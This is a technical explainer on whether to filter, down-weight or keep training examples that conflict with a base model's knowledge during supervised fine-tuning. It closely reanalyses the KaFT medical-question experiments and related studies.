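# Filtering or keeping conflicting examples in supervised fine-tuning

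## What a conflicting training example is and what can be done with it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model, called the base model, on examples that each pair a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or to adapt a model to a field such as medicine or law. Some of the examples, called conflicting examples, will disagree with what the base model learned in pretraining. Given the same prompt before SFT, the base model gives a different answer, in some cases every time it is asked.

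Developers can find conflicting examples before training and then decide what to do with them. The examples a model gets wrong may teach it more than those it already gets right, but they also conflict most with what it has learned. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *KaFT* that training only on the quarter of a medical question set that the model missed most often severely reduced accuracy. Mixing some of that quarter back into the rest, however, could work better than leaving it out.

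### The training objective

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. SFT takes a prompt $x$ and a given answer $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ and goes through the answer one token at a time, reading off the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The loss on one example is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed, which appears in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) under the name of token-level negative log-likelihood:

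$$\ell(x, y) = -\big[\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \cdots + \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives to a token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of $\ell$ over all examples in the dataset, which means making the given answers more probable. The prompt's tokens can be left out of the sum. For instance, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) computed the loss on answers only in *Learning or Self-aligning?*.

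Every example enters this average with the same weight, whether the base model already knew the answer, the fact was new to it, or it strongly preferred a different answer. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general loss that multiplies each logarithm by a factor $w_t$. Standard SFT is the case where $w_t = 1$ throughout.

Tokens with equal weight can still have unequal influence, though. The model computes a raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the given token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability. The size of this derivative is close to zero at $p = 0.99$ and close to its maximum at $p = 0.01$. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that the damage is worst where the model puts most of its probability on one different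 token, because fitting the given token then takes large parameter changes that can overwrite general abilities. So if a developer does nothing about conflicting examples, those examples in effect have the most influence on the model.

### Testing an example before training

A base model has not learned to answer questions on request, so testers show it a few solved questions followed by the training question without its answer. Ren and colleagues collected one response per question this way and treated it as what the model knows. They counted an example as consistent with the model if the response matched the example's answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

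Testing a model with one answer per question takes little compute but is rather unreliable. A different choice of solved questions can change the answer, and the model can also be right by luck. If a model knows 500 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, it will get about 125 of those right by chance, so about a fifth of the 625 examples that pass the test will be lucky guesses.

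Sampling many answers gives a finer measure, the agreement score: the number of sampled answers that match the given answer, divided by the number sampled. Zhong and colleagues put the options of each question in ten different orders and drew ten answers per order, at a setting random enough for less probable answers to appear. That makes 100 answers per question. (They call the result a conflict score, although a high value means little conflict.)

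One of the solved questions in their prompt can serve as a case. A boy is born at 39 weeks after an ultrasound showed a defect in the pleuroperitoneal membrane, which forms part of the diaphragm. What will further examination most likely show? The options are part of the stomach in the chest, a ring of pancreas around the duodenum, a thickened stomach outlet, and large bowel in the groin canal. The given answer is the stomach. Now imagine three base models, with invented counts for their 100 answers:

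| Stomach in chest (given) | Pancreatic ring | Thickened outlet | Bowel in groin | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 27 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 92 | 3 | 2 | 0.03 |

The model in the top row mostly agrees with the example. The model in the middle row performs like a random guesser. Guessing among four options scores 0.25 on average, and 100 independent guesses usually score between 0.16 and 0.34. A score of 0.03 is far too low to come from guessing. The model in the bottom row consistently prefers one particular wrong option, which is what people mean when they say a language model has "a firm wrong belief".

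The answers may not be independent, because some models favor a letter regardless of the option beside it. If the options stayed in one order, a model that always answered "A" would score 1 on about a quarter of the questions and 0 on the rest, even if it had no beliefs about medicine. Shuffling the options mostly fixes this. But with ten different orders drawn at random from the 24 possible, the correct option will never be in position A for about 2% of questions, and the model would still score 0 on those. A score near 0 on a multiple-choice question therefore suggests a firm wrong answer but does not prove one.

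On open-ended questions, a model that doesn't know the answer will usually score 0, because a blind guess almost never matches. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested short factual questions with ten different prompts. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones, which gave 170 answers per question. If none of them match the given answer, the example counts as unknown, the lowest of their four categories. One such question asks where Benedict is located. The given answer is Hubbard County, and the base model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. That spread suggests the model doesn't know. A model that answered "Louisiana" 170 times would also score 0, and only the spread of the wrong answers would distinguish the two cases.

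A 0 also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but still ranked it above every incorrect candidate. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. The first token gives away part of the answer, so not every correction shows that the model held the fact. But for most of the corrected errors, the same model could also reach the answer by reasoning, without being given the first token.

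Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the gap between storing a fact and recalling it on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of them with the relation reversed. For example, a model may say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without extended reasoning. A standard looser than four correct answers would shrink the gap, but it is fairly clear that a good share of what looks like missing knowledge in strong models is failed recall.

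Tests can also err the other way. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) warns that a model with no real knowledge of a claim may still give a matching response if the probing question closely mirrors the claim's wording. An agreement score therefore always depends on how the question is asked.

### Four reasons for a low score

The base model may lack a fact because its pretraining data contained it too rarely or not at all. Its answers then vary or default to something generic. A model that has learned the fact but fails to recall it can get the same score, but the remedy may differ because training could help the model recall the fact.

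The model may instead hold a firm contrary belief, so that its answers agree with each other but disagree with the example. Even then, it may still know the correct fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) treat knowledge and certainty as separate axes and find all four combinations. In one of them, a model can give the correct answer when asked directly but gives a wrong one with high certainty under another prompt.

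A model may also fail to produce an example's answer because the problem is too hard. In MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 clinical questions, a model must read a patient's notes and compute a medical risk score. To do this, it has to find each criterion in the text, decide whether the patient meets it, and add up the points. A model can know the scoring rule and still get one criterion wrong in most attempts. It can't do the whole task reliably, even though it isn't missing any facts and nothing in it contradicts the answer.

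Sometimes the given answer is wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) rechecked MedCalc-Bench, whose answers came partly from an older language model, and concluded that at least 27% of its test answers were likely wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Physicians then worked through 50 of the cases with the largest disagreement. Their answers agreed with the original ones 20% of the time and with the recomputed ones 74% of the time. Because of how these cases were selected, the 20% figure is a poor estimate of accuracy across the whole dataset. A model trained on the recomputed answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on the physician-labeled cases than one trained on the originals. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, where the answer key determines the reward, but SFT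 copies the answer key even more directly.

MedQA, the source of KaFT's medical questions, has defects. Physicians who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that refer to a missing photograph, electrocardiogram or summary. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), clinicians rated MedQA questions for missing information, wrong answers and ambiguity, and could choose several options where more than one seemed right. Their choices overlapped by about 75% when they had seen the official answer and by about 50% when they had not. If clinicians differ that much, a model's disagreement with the official answer is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

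Wrong answers are also more common among low-scoring examples. Suppose 30 of 1,000 examples have wrong answers, and the base model would answer all 30 correctly. Those 30 will probably be among the 250 lowest-scoring examples, making up 12% of that group compared with 3% of the full set. A score near 0 shows that the model's answer strongly conflicts with the example's, but not which answer is right.

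Studies often lump these reasons together. The inconsistent set of Ren and colleagues contains every question the model missed, regardless of why. Zhong and colleagues describe a conflict between the model's knowledge and the data, but they explain it partly by rare and recent facts that pretraining never covered, which is ignorance rather than conflict in the everyday sense. Their lowest group is also relative, because it is the bottom quarter of the dataset whatever its scores. Gekhman and colleagues mostly exclude hard problems by using simple factual questions, but a firm contrary belief and a faulty answer key can both still produce a 0. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate missing knowledge, contrary belief and contradictory data. They flag a contrary belief when the model gives a wrong option more than a set probability. A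 result about "conflicting examples" may therefore concern any mixture of the four reasons, and the mixture changes with the dataset and the base model.

### The options and the trade-off

Apart from rewriting, every way of handling a conflicting example amounts to choosing its loss weight, the factor by which its loss is multiplied in training. Training on it in full leaves the weight at 1, and discarding it sets the weight to 0. Zhong and colleagues gave the lowest-scoring quarter of examples a weight of 0.1, the next quarter 0.5 and the rest 1. Keeping a random fraction gives some conflicting examples a weight of 1 and the others 0. Keeping a random tenth of them adds the same amount to the loss on average as giving them all a weight of 0.1, but the model then trains on a few conflicting examples at full weight instead of all of them at a low weight.

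Rewriting changes the answer and keeps the prompt. What goes in its place varies a good deal:

- the base model's own answer, even where it is wrong, as Ren and colleagues did to test whether agreement matters more than truth;
- "I don't know", which Gekhman and colleagues tried on unknown facts;
- for long answers, a version without the claims the model cannot recall, the approach of *Stick to What You Know*;
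- a corrected answer, where the original was faulty.

A developer who trains on all the examples can stop when accuracy on held-out questions peaks (early stopping) or continue until the model has fitted every example.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to learn a dosing guideline that changed last year. The base model has read thousands of pages with the old dose, so every example with the new dose conflicts with what it learned. Discarding those examples avoids the forgetting (the loss of existing knowledge or skill) that fitting them might cause, but the model will keep recommending the old dose. Protecting existing knowledge this way is worth little when the discarded examples contain what the training was meant to teach.

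Filtering also has less obvious losses. Gekhman and colleagues point out that unknown examples can teach a model to express uncertainty, which it cannot learn from a dataset without them. Xue and colleagues found that removing every sample flagged as contradicting another often removed informative examples too. Removing an example with a wrong answer is no loss, but correcting the answer is better.

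The better the base model is, the more it should be trusted over the data. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives across 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Where the model was already strong in a field, objectives that give less weight to improbable tokens beat the standard loss. Where it was weak, the standard loss won, and in between neither was consistently better. The comparison concerns tokens, but I see no reason why the same logic should not extend to whole examples, so that a conflict with a strong model would be a better warning sign than a conflict with a weak one.

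### Counting what is kept, and against what

Two percentages are easy to confuse. The retained fraction is the part of the conflicting examples that stays in, from 0 to 1. The training-set share is the part of the final training set that consists of conflicting examples. Take 1,000 examples, of which 200 conflict with the base model:

| Retained fraction | Conflicting examples kept | Size if nothing replaces the rest | Training-set share | Share if replacements restore 1,000 |
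|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 850 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 900 | 11.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |

Keeping half of the conflicting examples is different from having a training set that is half conflicting. With this dataset, reaching a 50% share would require removing 600 of the 800 examples that do not conflict. A finding that "25% works best" is useful only if the reader knows which percentage it refers to.

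The last column shows a difference in experimental design that matters more than the arithmetic. When researchers remove conflicting examples, they can replace them with others or let the set shrink. If they keep the size fixed and accuracy falls as the share of conflicting examples rises, those examples may be harmful, or they may be harmless but taking the place of better ones. Gekhman and colleagues saw this problem in their own fixed-size runs and added a second comparison. They took a set with 25% unknown examples, deleted those, and trained on the remaining 75% without replacing them. If the model trained on the smaller set does as well, the deleted examples were neutral, and if it does better, they were harmful.

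Removing examples also introduces a confound, because a smaller set usually means less training. Zhong and colleagues trained for a single pass over 10,178 questions in batches of 16, which takes about 636 parameter updates. Dropping a quarter of the data would cut that to about 477. Removing the same number of examples at random controls for this, because it shortens training equally. Rewriting examples avoids the problem, since Ren and colleagues could change only the answers and keep the prompts and the size of the set constant.

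The relevant comparison depends on the data budget, which is the number of examples a developer may train on. If they are choosing 1,000 examples from a pool of 50,000, each conflicting example they include takes the place of another, so the fixed-size result applies. A developer deciding whether to delete part of a finished dataset has no replacements for the deleted examples and needs the result for filtering that shrinks the dataset.

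## Mixing experiment: adding back some of the most-missed medical questions

Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a developer keeps only some of the conflicting examples, and then proposed a weighting method called KaFT (knowledge-aware fine-tuning). They used the 10,178 training questions of MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (LLaMA3-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B). Scoring the dataset took 100 answers per question, or about a million per model.

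For each model, they ranked the questions by agreement score and split them into four equal groups of about 2,544, which they call "right", "might-right", "might-wrong" and "wrong". "Wrong" is a little misleading because it refers to the model's answers, not the answer key, so the groups are called best-known, mostly known, shaky and most-missed below.

All training used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, and made a single pass over the data. The six test sets contain 24,290 multiple-choice questions in total. Three sets are in English (MedQA's test questions, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU) and three are in Chinese (CMB, CMExam and the medical part of CMMLU). The main score is the plain average of the six accuracies, so a set with 1,089 questions counts as much as one with 9,998.

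### Training on one group at a time

Zhong and colleagues first trained each model on one group alone. A random quarter of the questions served as a control for the smaller amount of data. These are the average scores in percent:

| Training questions | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.28 | 63.93 | 54.16 | 45.31 |
| Best-known | 46.29 | 63.89 | 54.77 | 46.98 |
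| Mostly known | 47.41 | 64.65 | 55.39 | 46.05 |
| Shaky | 45.89 | 56.84 | 54.23 | 42.02 |
| Most-missed | 24.35 | 20.64 | 27.16 | 21.77 |
| Random quarter | 46.75 | 64.19 | 54.38 | 46.51 |
| All 10,178 | 46.61 | 64.19 | 54.62 | 47.22 |

The mostly known questions worked best for three of the four models, but LLaMA3-3B did better with its best-known questions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models had little left to learn from questions they already answered reliably, and that the mostly known ones helped them use knowledge they had but could not always produce.

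Training only on the most-missed questions caused every model's performance to collapse. The bottom two rows show that this harm depends heavily on what other questions are in the training data. A random quarter of the dataset and the full set both contain about 25% most-missed questions, and with either one the harm nearly disappears. The collapse is therefore weak evidence for removing these questions from a mixed dataset.

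The random quarter also did about as well as the full set on this average, within 0.8 points on every model. But the full set was ahead by 1 to 4 points on MedQA's own test questions.

### Guessing or learning

MedQA has a four-option and a five-option version. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors in model reasoning, describes the five-option version. The prompt in the KaFT study offers only A to D, so random guessing scores 25%.

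Zhong and colleagues also divided the MedQA test questions into the same four groups, about 318 questions in each, and tested the LLaMA3-8B models on them separately. Each row of this table is a trained model, and each column a group of test questions:

| Trained on | Most-missed | Shaky | Mostly known | Best-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-missed | 28.93 | 27.99 | 25.79 | 25.08 |
| Shaky | 12.58 | 51.57 | 87.42 | 98.75 |
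| Mostly known | 5.66 | 48.43 | 88.05 | 99.69 |
| Best-known | 7.55 | 47.17 | 88.36 | 98.75 |

In their reading, the model in the top row got better at the most-missed questions and worse at all the others. But its score of 28.93% on the most-missed questions, against 5.66%, amounts to 92 correct answers out of 318, and blind guessing would give about 80, plus or minus 8. The other three models score so low in that column because it holds the questions on which LLaMA3-8B tends to prefer a wrong option. A model that lost all its medical knowledge and picked letters at random would therefore improve there from 6% to 25%. The top row is close to 25% in every column, so there is little reason to think the model learned any medicine from the most-missed group.

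The model trained on shaky questions is more likely to have actually learned something. It got 40 of the most-missed test questions right, compared with 18 and 24 for the models trained on better-known groups, and lost almost no accuracy on the questions LLaMA3-8B already knew. Part of that gain could still come from the model answering less confidently on questions it used to get firmly wrong.

Guessing does not explain Qwen1.5-7B's MedQA score of 15.63% after training on its most-missed group. The model answered 199 questions correctly, while guessing would give about 318, and the gap is far too large to be bad luck. One possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid whichever option it would have chosen before. In the most-missed group, that rule nearly always eliminates a wrong option, so following it easily reduces the training loss. A model that followed the rule perfectly,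 and chose evenly among the other three options, would miss every question the base model got right and answer a third of the rest correctly. The base model missed 51% of the MedQA test, so this model would score 17%. On the medical part of MMLU, the rule predicts 12%, and the trained model scored 14.72%. The rule does not fit the other four sets, where it predicts 8% to 17% and the model scored between 20% and 30%. Another possibility, at least for the models nearer to 25%, is that they always chose the same letter. Counting the letters each model chose would help to separate these explanations.

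### How the detection method changes the damage

The severity of the collapse also depends on how the testers find the most-missed questions. Zhong and colleagues repeated the selection for LLaMA3-8B with simpler tests and trained on whatever quarter came out as the worst:

| Test used to find the worst quarter | Average score | Drop from a random quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ten option orders, ten sampled answers each | 27.16 | 27.22 |
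| Ten option orders, the most probable answer each | 30.15 | 24.23 |
| One option order, several sampled answers | 38.96 | 15.42 |
| One option order, the most probable answer | 49.00 | 5.38 |

They take a larger drop as a sign of better detection. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the questions that do the most damage on their own. But a larger drop doesn't show that the test finds missing knowledge more accurately, because a group of questions with faulty answer keys would also do damage.

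Most of the difference comes from shuffling the options. Without shuffling, the worst quarter includes many questions that a model misses only because it prefers one letter. The simplest test, which uses one answer per question, also gives only a pass or a fail. LLaMA3-8B misses about 40% of MedQA's test questions. If it misses training questions at a similar rate, pass-or-fail results can't show which of the missed questions belong in the worst 25%. A developer who uses this test will get a much milder group of "conflicting examples", and the best fraction to keep may be different.

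A stricter test could also gather more questions with wrong answer keys. *FindTheFlaws* selected 319 MedQA questions so that an older GPT-4 model disagreed with the key on 80% of them. Clinicians reviewed the model's arguments, and when they also disagreed with the key, it was not always clear whether the question was hard, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. The KaFT study has no medical review of the most-missed group, so the share of bad questions in that group is unknown.

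### Keeping a fraction of the most-missed questions

For the mixing experiment itself, Zhong and colleagues kept the three better-known groups whole and added back a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the most-missed group. They averaged over three random draws. The paper's table of these results seems to have the names of its two models swapped, because the 0% and 100% rows under each name match the other model's scores in the main results. With the names corrected, the scores are:

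| Retained fraction | Most-missed questions kept | Training-set share | Mistral-7B, six sets | LLaMA3-3B, six sets | Mistral-7B, MedQA only | LLaMA3-3B, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 48.22 | 46.98 | 58.37 | 52.95 |
| 0.25 | 636 | 7.7% | 48.79 | 47.15 | 58.29 | 53.73 |
| 0.5 | 1,272 | 14.3% | 48.78 | 46.62 | 60.02 | 54.91 |
| 0.75 | 1,908 | 20.0% | 48.34 | 47.27 | 61.19 | 55.85 |
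| 1 | 2,544 | 25.0% | 46.61 | 47.22 | 59.86 | 54.99 |

Keeping 25% of the conflicting examples adds 636 questions to the 7,634 others, so they make up less than 8% of the training set. Compared with discarding all the conflicting examples, this improved the score by 0.57 points on Mistral-7B and 0.17 points on LLaMA3-3B.

Those gains are small. Given the size of the test sets, each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 0% and 100% settings involve no random draw, and their scores match the main results exactly, so they may come from one training run each. LLaMA3-3B shows no clear peak. Its score at 25% is slightly higher than at 0%, its score at 50% is lower, and its score at 75% is the highest by a very small margin.

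The 0.57-point gain on Mistral-7B also comes almost entirely from one test set, the medical part of CMMLU, where accuracy rose by 3.08 points. That rise accounts for 0.51 points of the gain, though the set has only 1,140 questions, under 5% of the total. If every test question counts equally, keeping 25% raises accuracy by just 0.03 points on Mistral-7B and lowers it by 0.12 on LLaMA3-3B, so the advice to keep about a quarter is weaker than it first appears.

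The MedQA results are more consistent. Both models did best with 75% of the most-missed questions in the mix, scoring almost 3 points higher than when all of them were discarded. MedQA is the test closest to the training data in language, style and exam system. On the three Chinese sets, Mistral-7B averaged 37.99 with 25% of the questions retained and 36.22 with 75%. A developer who cares about the exam in the training set should therefore probably keep more of the conflicting questions than one who wants the model to stay good at medicine in another language. This conclusion is tentative because the experiment covered only two models and modest test sets, but it fits the worry that conflicting examples teach a model things specific to the training exam while disturbing its more general medical ability.

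### Why a weight of 0.1 is like keeping a tenth

After the mixing experiment, Zhong and colleagues switched from adding back a fraction of the most-missed questions to weighting the training loss, a method they call KaFT. The most-missed group gets a weight of 0.1, the shaky group 0.5 and the rest 1. They call these weights "rewards", although KaFT is ordinary SFT, not reinforcement learning.

Weighting and keeping a random fraction are closely related. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$, which determines how training on that example would change the parameters. With weights $w_i$, the average gradient over $N$ examples is

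$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, g_i$$

Suppose a developer instead keeps each example with probability $w_i$ and gives those that remain full weight. Let $z_i$ be 1 if example $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. The expected value of $z_i$ is $w_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, g_i\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, g_i$$

The two expressions are equal, so KaFT has the same expected gradient as keeping a tenth of the most-missed questions and half of the shaky ones.

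The individual updates still differ. In a batch of 16 questions with four from the most-missed group, weighting lets all four contribute at a tenth of their normal strength. If the developer instead drops nine in ten of the most-missed questions at random, about two-thirds of such batches will have none left, and the rest will have at least one at full strength.

The equality also holds only at a given setting of the parameters. Once two runs have made different updates, their gradients differ too. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) describes a one-parameter model where this matters a lot. The parameter can settle at a good value or a worse one, and the examples that favor the good value are 60% of the population but 10% of the sample. Giving those examples a weight of 6 corrected the imbalance on average,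 but the occasional huge updates moved the parameter away from the good value within a few steps. Drawing the examples more often, at normal weight, kept it there. KaFT never raises a weight above 1, so it should be much less prone to this problem.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved the same equality for training on the whole dataset at once and compared the two approaches on machine translation, where some languages have far less data than others. Sampling the rare language more often made training converge faster than weighting its loss more heavily, but made overfitting more likely. With enough training, both approaches reached the same loss.

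If one quarter of the data has a weight of 0.1 and all gradients are about equally large, weighting adds noise, making the mean squared size of a single example's gradient about 25% higher than under equivalent sampling with full batches. If the gradients in that quarter are more than about three times as large as the others, weighting is less noisy than sampling. Conflicting examples tend to have large gradients, so weighting may suit them better than rare languages.

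KaFT provides some evidence that the two approaches work alike in practice. On Mistral-7B, with the shaky group at full weight, a weight of 0.5 on the most-missed questions gave an average of 48.85. Keeping half of them gave 48.78.

### Full training, discarding and weighting compared

The main comparison covers all four models, with the average over the six medical sets again in percent:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-3B |
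|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 46.61 | 64.19 | 54.62 | 47.22 |
| Most-missed group discarded | 48.22 | 64.50 | 55.33 | 46.98 |
| KaFT weights | 49.01 | 65.25 | 55.96 | 48.30 |

(A further baseline, which replaces the answers to the most-missed questions with the model's own, comes from Ren and colleagues.)

Discarding the most-missed questions beat full training on three models and lost on LLaMA3-3B. The largest gain, 1.61 points on Mistral-7B, comes mostly from a strange result on MedMCQA, where full training scored 43.75%, below the base model's 48.31%. Without that test set, the gain would be 0.47 points. The full-training run on Mistral-7B is suspect for another reason. When Zhong and colleagues kept the most-missed group at full weight and halved the weight of the shaky group, the average rose to 48.36, higher than when they discarded the most-missed group. The most-missed questions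 are therefore unlikely to explain full training's low score on Mistral-7B. On Qwen1.5-7B, the same change in weighting made practically no difference.

The KaFT weights did best on all four models, beating discarding by 0.63 to 1.32 points. If every test question counts equally, the lead shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.0 points but remains on every model, which makes it more robust than the gain from keeping 25%.

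Zhong and colleagues chose 0.1 and 0.5 because that pair scored best among nine combinations on the medical test sets, which they also use for the main comparison. This favors KaFT somewhat. However, they report the search only for Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, and the two LLaMA models also gained.

Outside medicine, discarding looked worse. Zhong and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B separately on history, engineering and law questions and tested each version on all three subjects:

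| Training subject | Base model | Full training | Most-missed group discarded | KaFT weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 53.47 | 65.87 | 64.00 | 66.67 |
| Engineering | 53.47 | 59.87 | 59.33 | 60.93 |
| Law | 53.47 | 63.20 | 61.87 | 64.27 |

Discarding did worse than full training every time here. The tests have only 250 questions per subject, so the losses correspond to 14, 4 and 10 questions out of 750, and KaFT's leads over full training correspond to between 6 and 8. None of these differences would mean much alone, but the direction is consistent. A plausible reason is that deleting a quarter of a dataset is likely to do more harm when training on it helps more. Full training improved the model by 6 to 12 points in these subjects, but by only 0.3 to 3.3 points on the medical average.

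The pattern reversed when models trained on medicine were tested on history, engineering and law. Discarding the conflicting questions beat training on the full set by 0.27 points on Mistral-7B and 1.33 on LLaMA3-3B. As with the Chinese medical sets, the conflicting questions seem to help on tests close to the training data and to be useless or slightly harmful on tests far from it.

### Which part of KaFT does the work

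KaFT differs from discarding in two ways: it keeps the most-missed questions at a tenth of their weight, and it halves the weight of the shaky ones. The main comparison can't separate these effects. The search over weights used 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each group but never 0. The discarding run can fill most of this gap, because it amounts to a weight of 0 on the most-missed group with everything else at 1:

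| Weight on most-missed questions (others at 1) | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 48.22 | 64.50 |
| 0.1 | 48.72 | 64.80 |
| 0.5 | 48.85 | 64.37 |
| 1 | 46.61 | 64.19 |

Raising the weight of the most-missed questions from 0 to 0.1 gained 0.50 points on Mistral-7B and 0.30 on Qwen1.5-7B. Also halving the shaky group's weight added another 0.29 and 0.45. So on Qwen1.5-7B, more than half of KaFT's lead over discarding comes from down-weighting the shaky questions. This makes sense, because that model scored 7 points lower when trained on the shaky group alone than when trained on a random quarter of the data.

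On Mistral-7B, the results for weights and fractions were fairly consistent. Every setting from a weight of 0.1 to a retained fraction of 0.5 scored between 48.7 and 48.9, and both ends scored lower. This pattern is harder to attribute to chance than a single good run at 25%. But all these settings are compared with the same discarding run, so if that run scored low by chance, they all look better than they should.

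The discarding run also had a quarter fewer parameter updates than the weighted runs. Some of the gain at 0.1 could therefore come from training on the other three groups' questions over more updates, rather than from the most-missed questions.

A run with weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 would settle much of this. The most-missed questions should stay in their batches with their loss multiplied by zero, to match KaFT's number of updates and gradient scale. If KaFT still does better across several random seeds, the benefit must come from the tenth of the loss that it keeps on those questions. A similar control would help the retained-fraction experiment, where each added most-missed question also lengthens training.

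Another variant in the study comes close to this missing run. It uses the agreement score as the weight, so a question that the model never answers correctly has no influence and one that it answers correctly 5% of the time has almost none. This variant beat discarding on all four models, by 0.27 to 0.60 points, and lost to KaFT's hand-picked weights by 0.19 to 0.90. Because its weights nearly eliminate the most-missed group, the gain over discarding most likely comes from the gradual weighting of the better-known groups. Zhong and colleagues think it did worse than KaFT because it gives less weight to the mostly known questions, which were the most useful in the group experiment.

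They also tried dividing LLaMA3-8B's questions into two, four and eight groups, tuning the weights by hand each time. The scores were 55.80, 55.96 and 56.16, respectively. These differences are too small to prove that finer groups are better, and more groups mean more weights to tune.

### Other languages and hallucination

The clearest support for discarding comes from MMedBench, a medical test in six languages. Discarding beat full training there on all four models, by 0.5 to 3.2 points averaged across the languages, and KaFT beat discarding by a further 0.2 to 0.9 points. But these comparisons can be fragile. MMedBench's English section has 1,273 questions, the same number as the MedQA test set, and is probably the same set. Discarding put Qwen1.5-7B 4.1 points ahead of full training on the English section but 0.5 points behind on MedQA. If the questions are the same, changing how the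 test presented them was enough to reverse the result.

To test for hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported content, Zhong and colleagues used HaluEval. The model reads an answer, a dialogue reply or a summary and says whether it contains hallucinated content, so a coin flip scores 50%:

| Method | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.79 | 55.85 |
| Most-missed group only | 50.01 | 46.61 |
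| Full training | 56.50 | 55.41 |
| Most-missed group discarded | 56.97 | 56.56 |
| KaFT weights | 58.48 | 57.43 |

They conclude that KaFT reduces hallucination. But the test measures how well a model detects invented content in someone else's text, and a model could improve at that while inventing just as much in its own answers. The low scores after training on the most-missed group may be another sign of the general collapse.

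### Later work

The closest thing so far to a replication of Zhong and colleagues' July 2025 study is *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026). It also weights examples by how often the base model answers them correctly, but it uses open-ended questions, which a model cannot get right by picking a letter. The researchers sampled five answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B and had another language model judge them. A question gets a weight of 1/6 if none of its sampled answers is correct, and the weight rises in equal steps to 1 if all five are.

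They also tried training only on questions that the model seemed to know. Their main method teaches the model to flag its uncertainty, which lowers plain accuracy, so the fairest comparison uses the version without that feature:

| Dataset | Questions never answered correctly | Full training | Known questions only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67% | 20.4 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HaluEval | 48% | 31.0 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
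| SciQ (science questions) | 14% | 62.7 | 63.9 | 65.9 |

On MedQA, as in KaFT, weighting beat both alternatives. Training only on known questions did worst, probably because it removed so much data. It dropped the two-thirds of questions to which the model gave no correct answer, while KaFT's discarding run dropped a quarter. Across the three datasets, discarding did worse than full training where many questions were unknown and better where few were. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests checking how much data a filter would remove before using it.

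Weighting also beat full training on all three datasets with a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, including by 2 points on MedQA. This study too lacks a run that sets only the lowest weight to zero, so it supports weighting in general more than it supports keeping the most-missed examples. (*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* cites KaFT as a method for multiple-choice questions. The lead author of KaFT has also turned the idea of conflict into a way of choosing training data, called KDS, in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025).)

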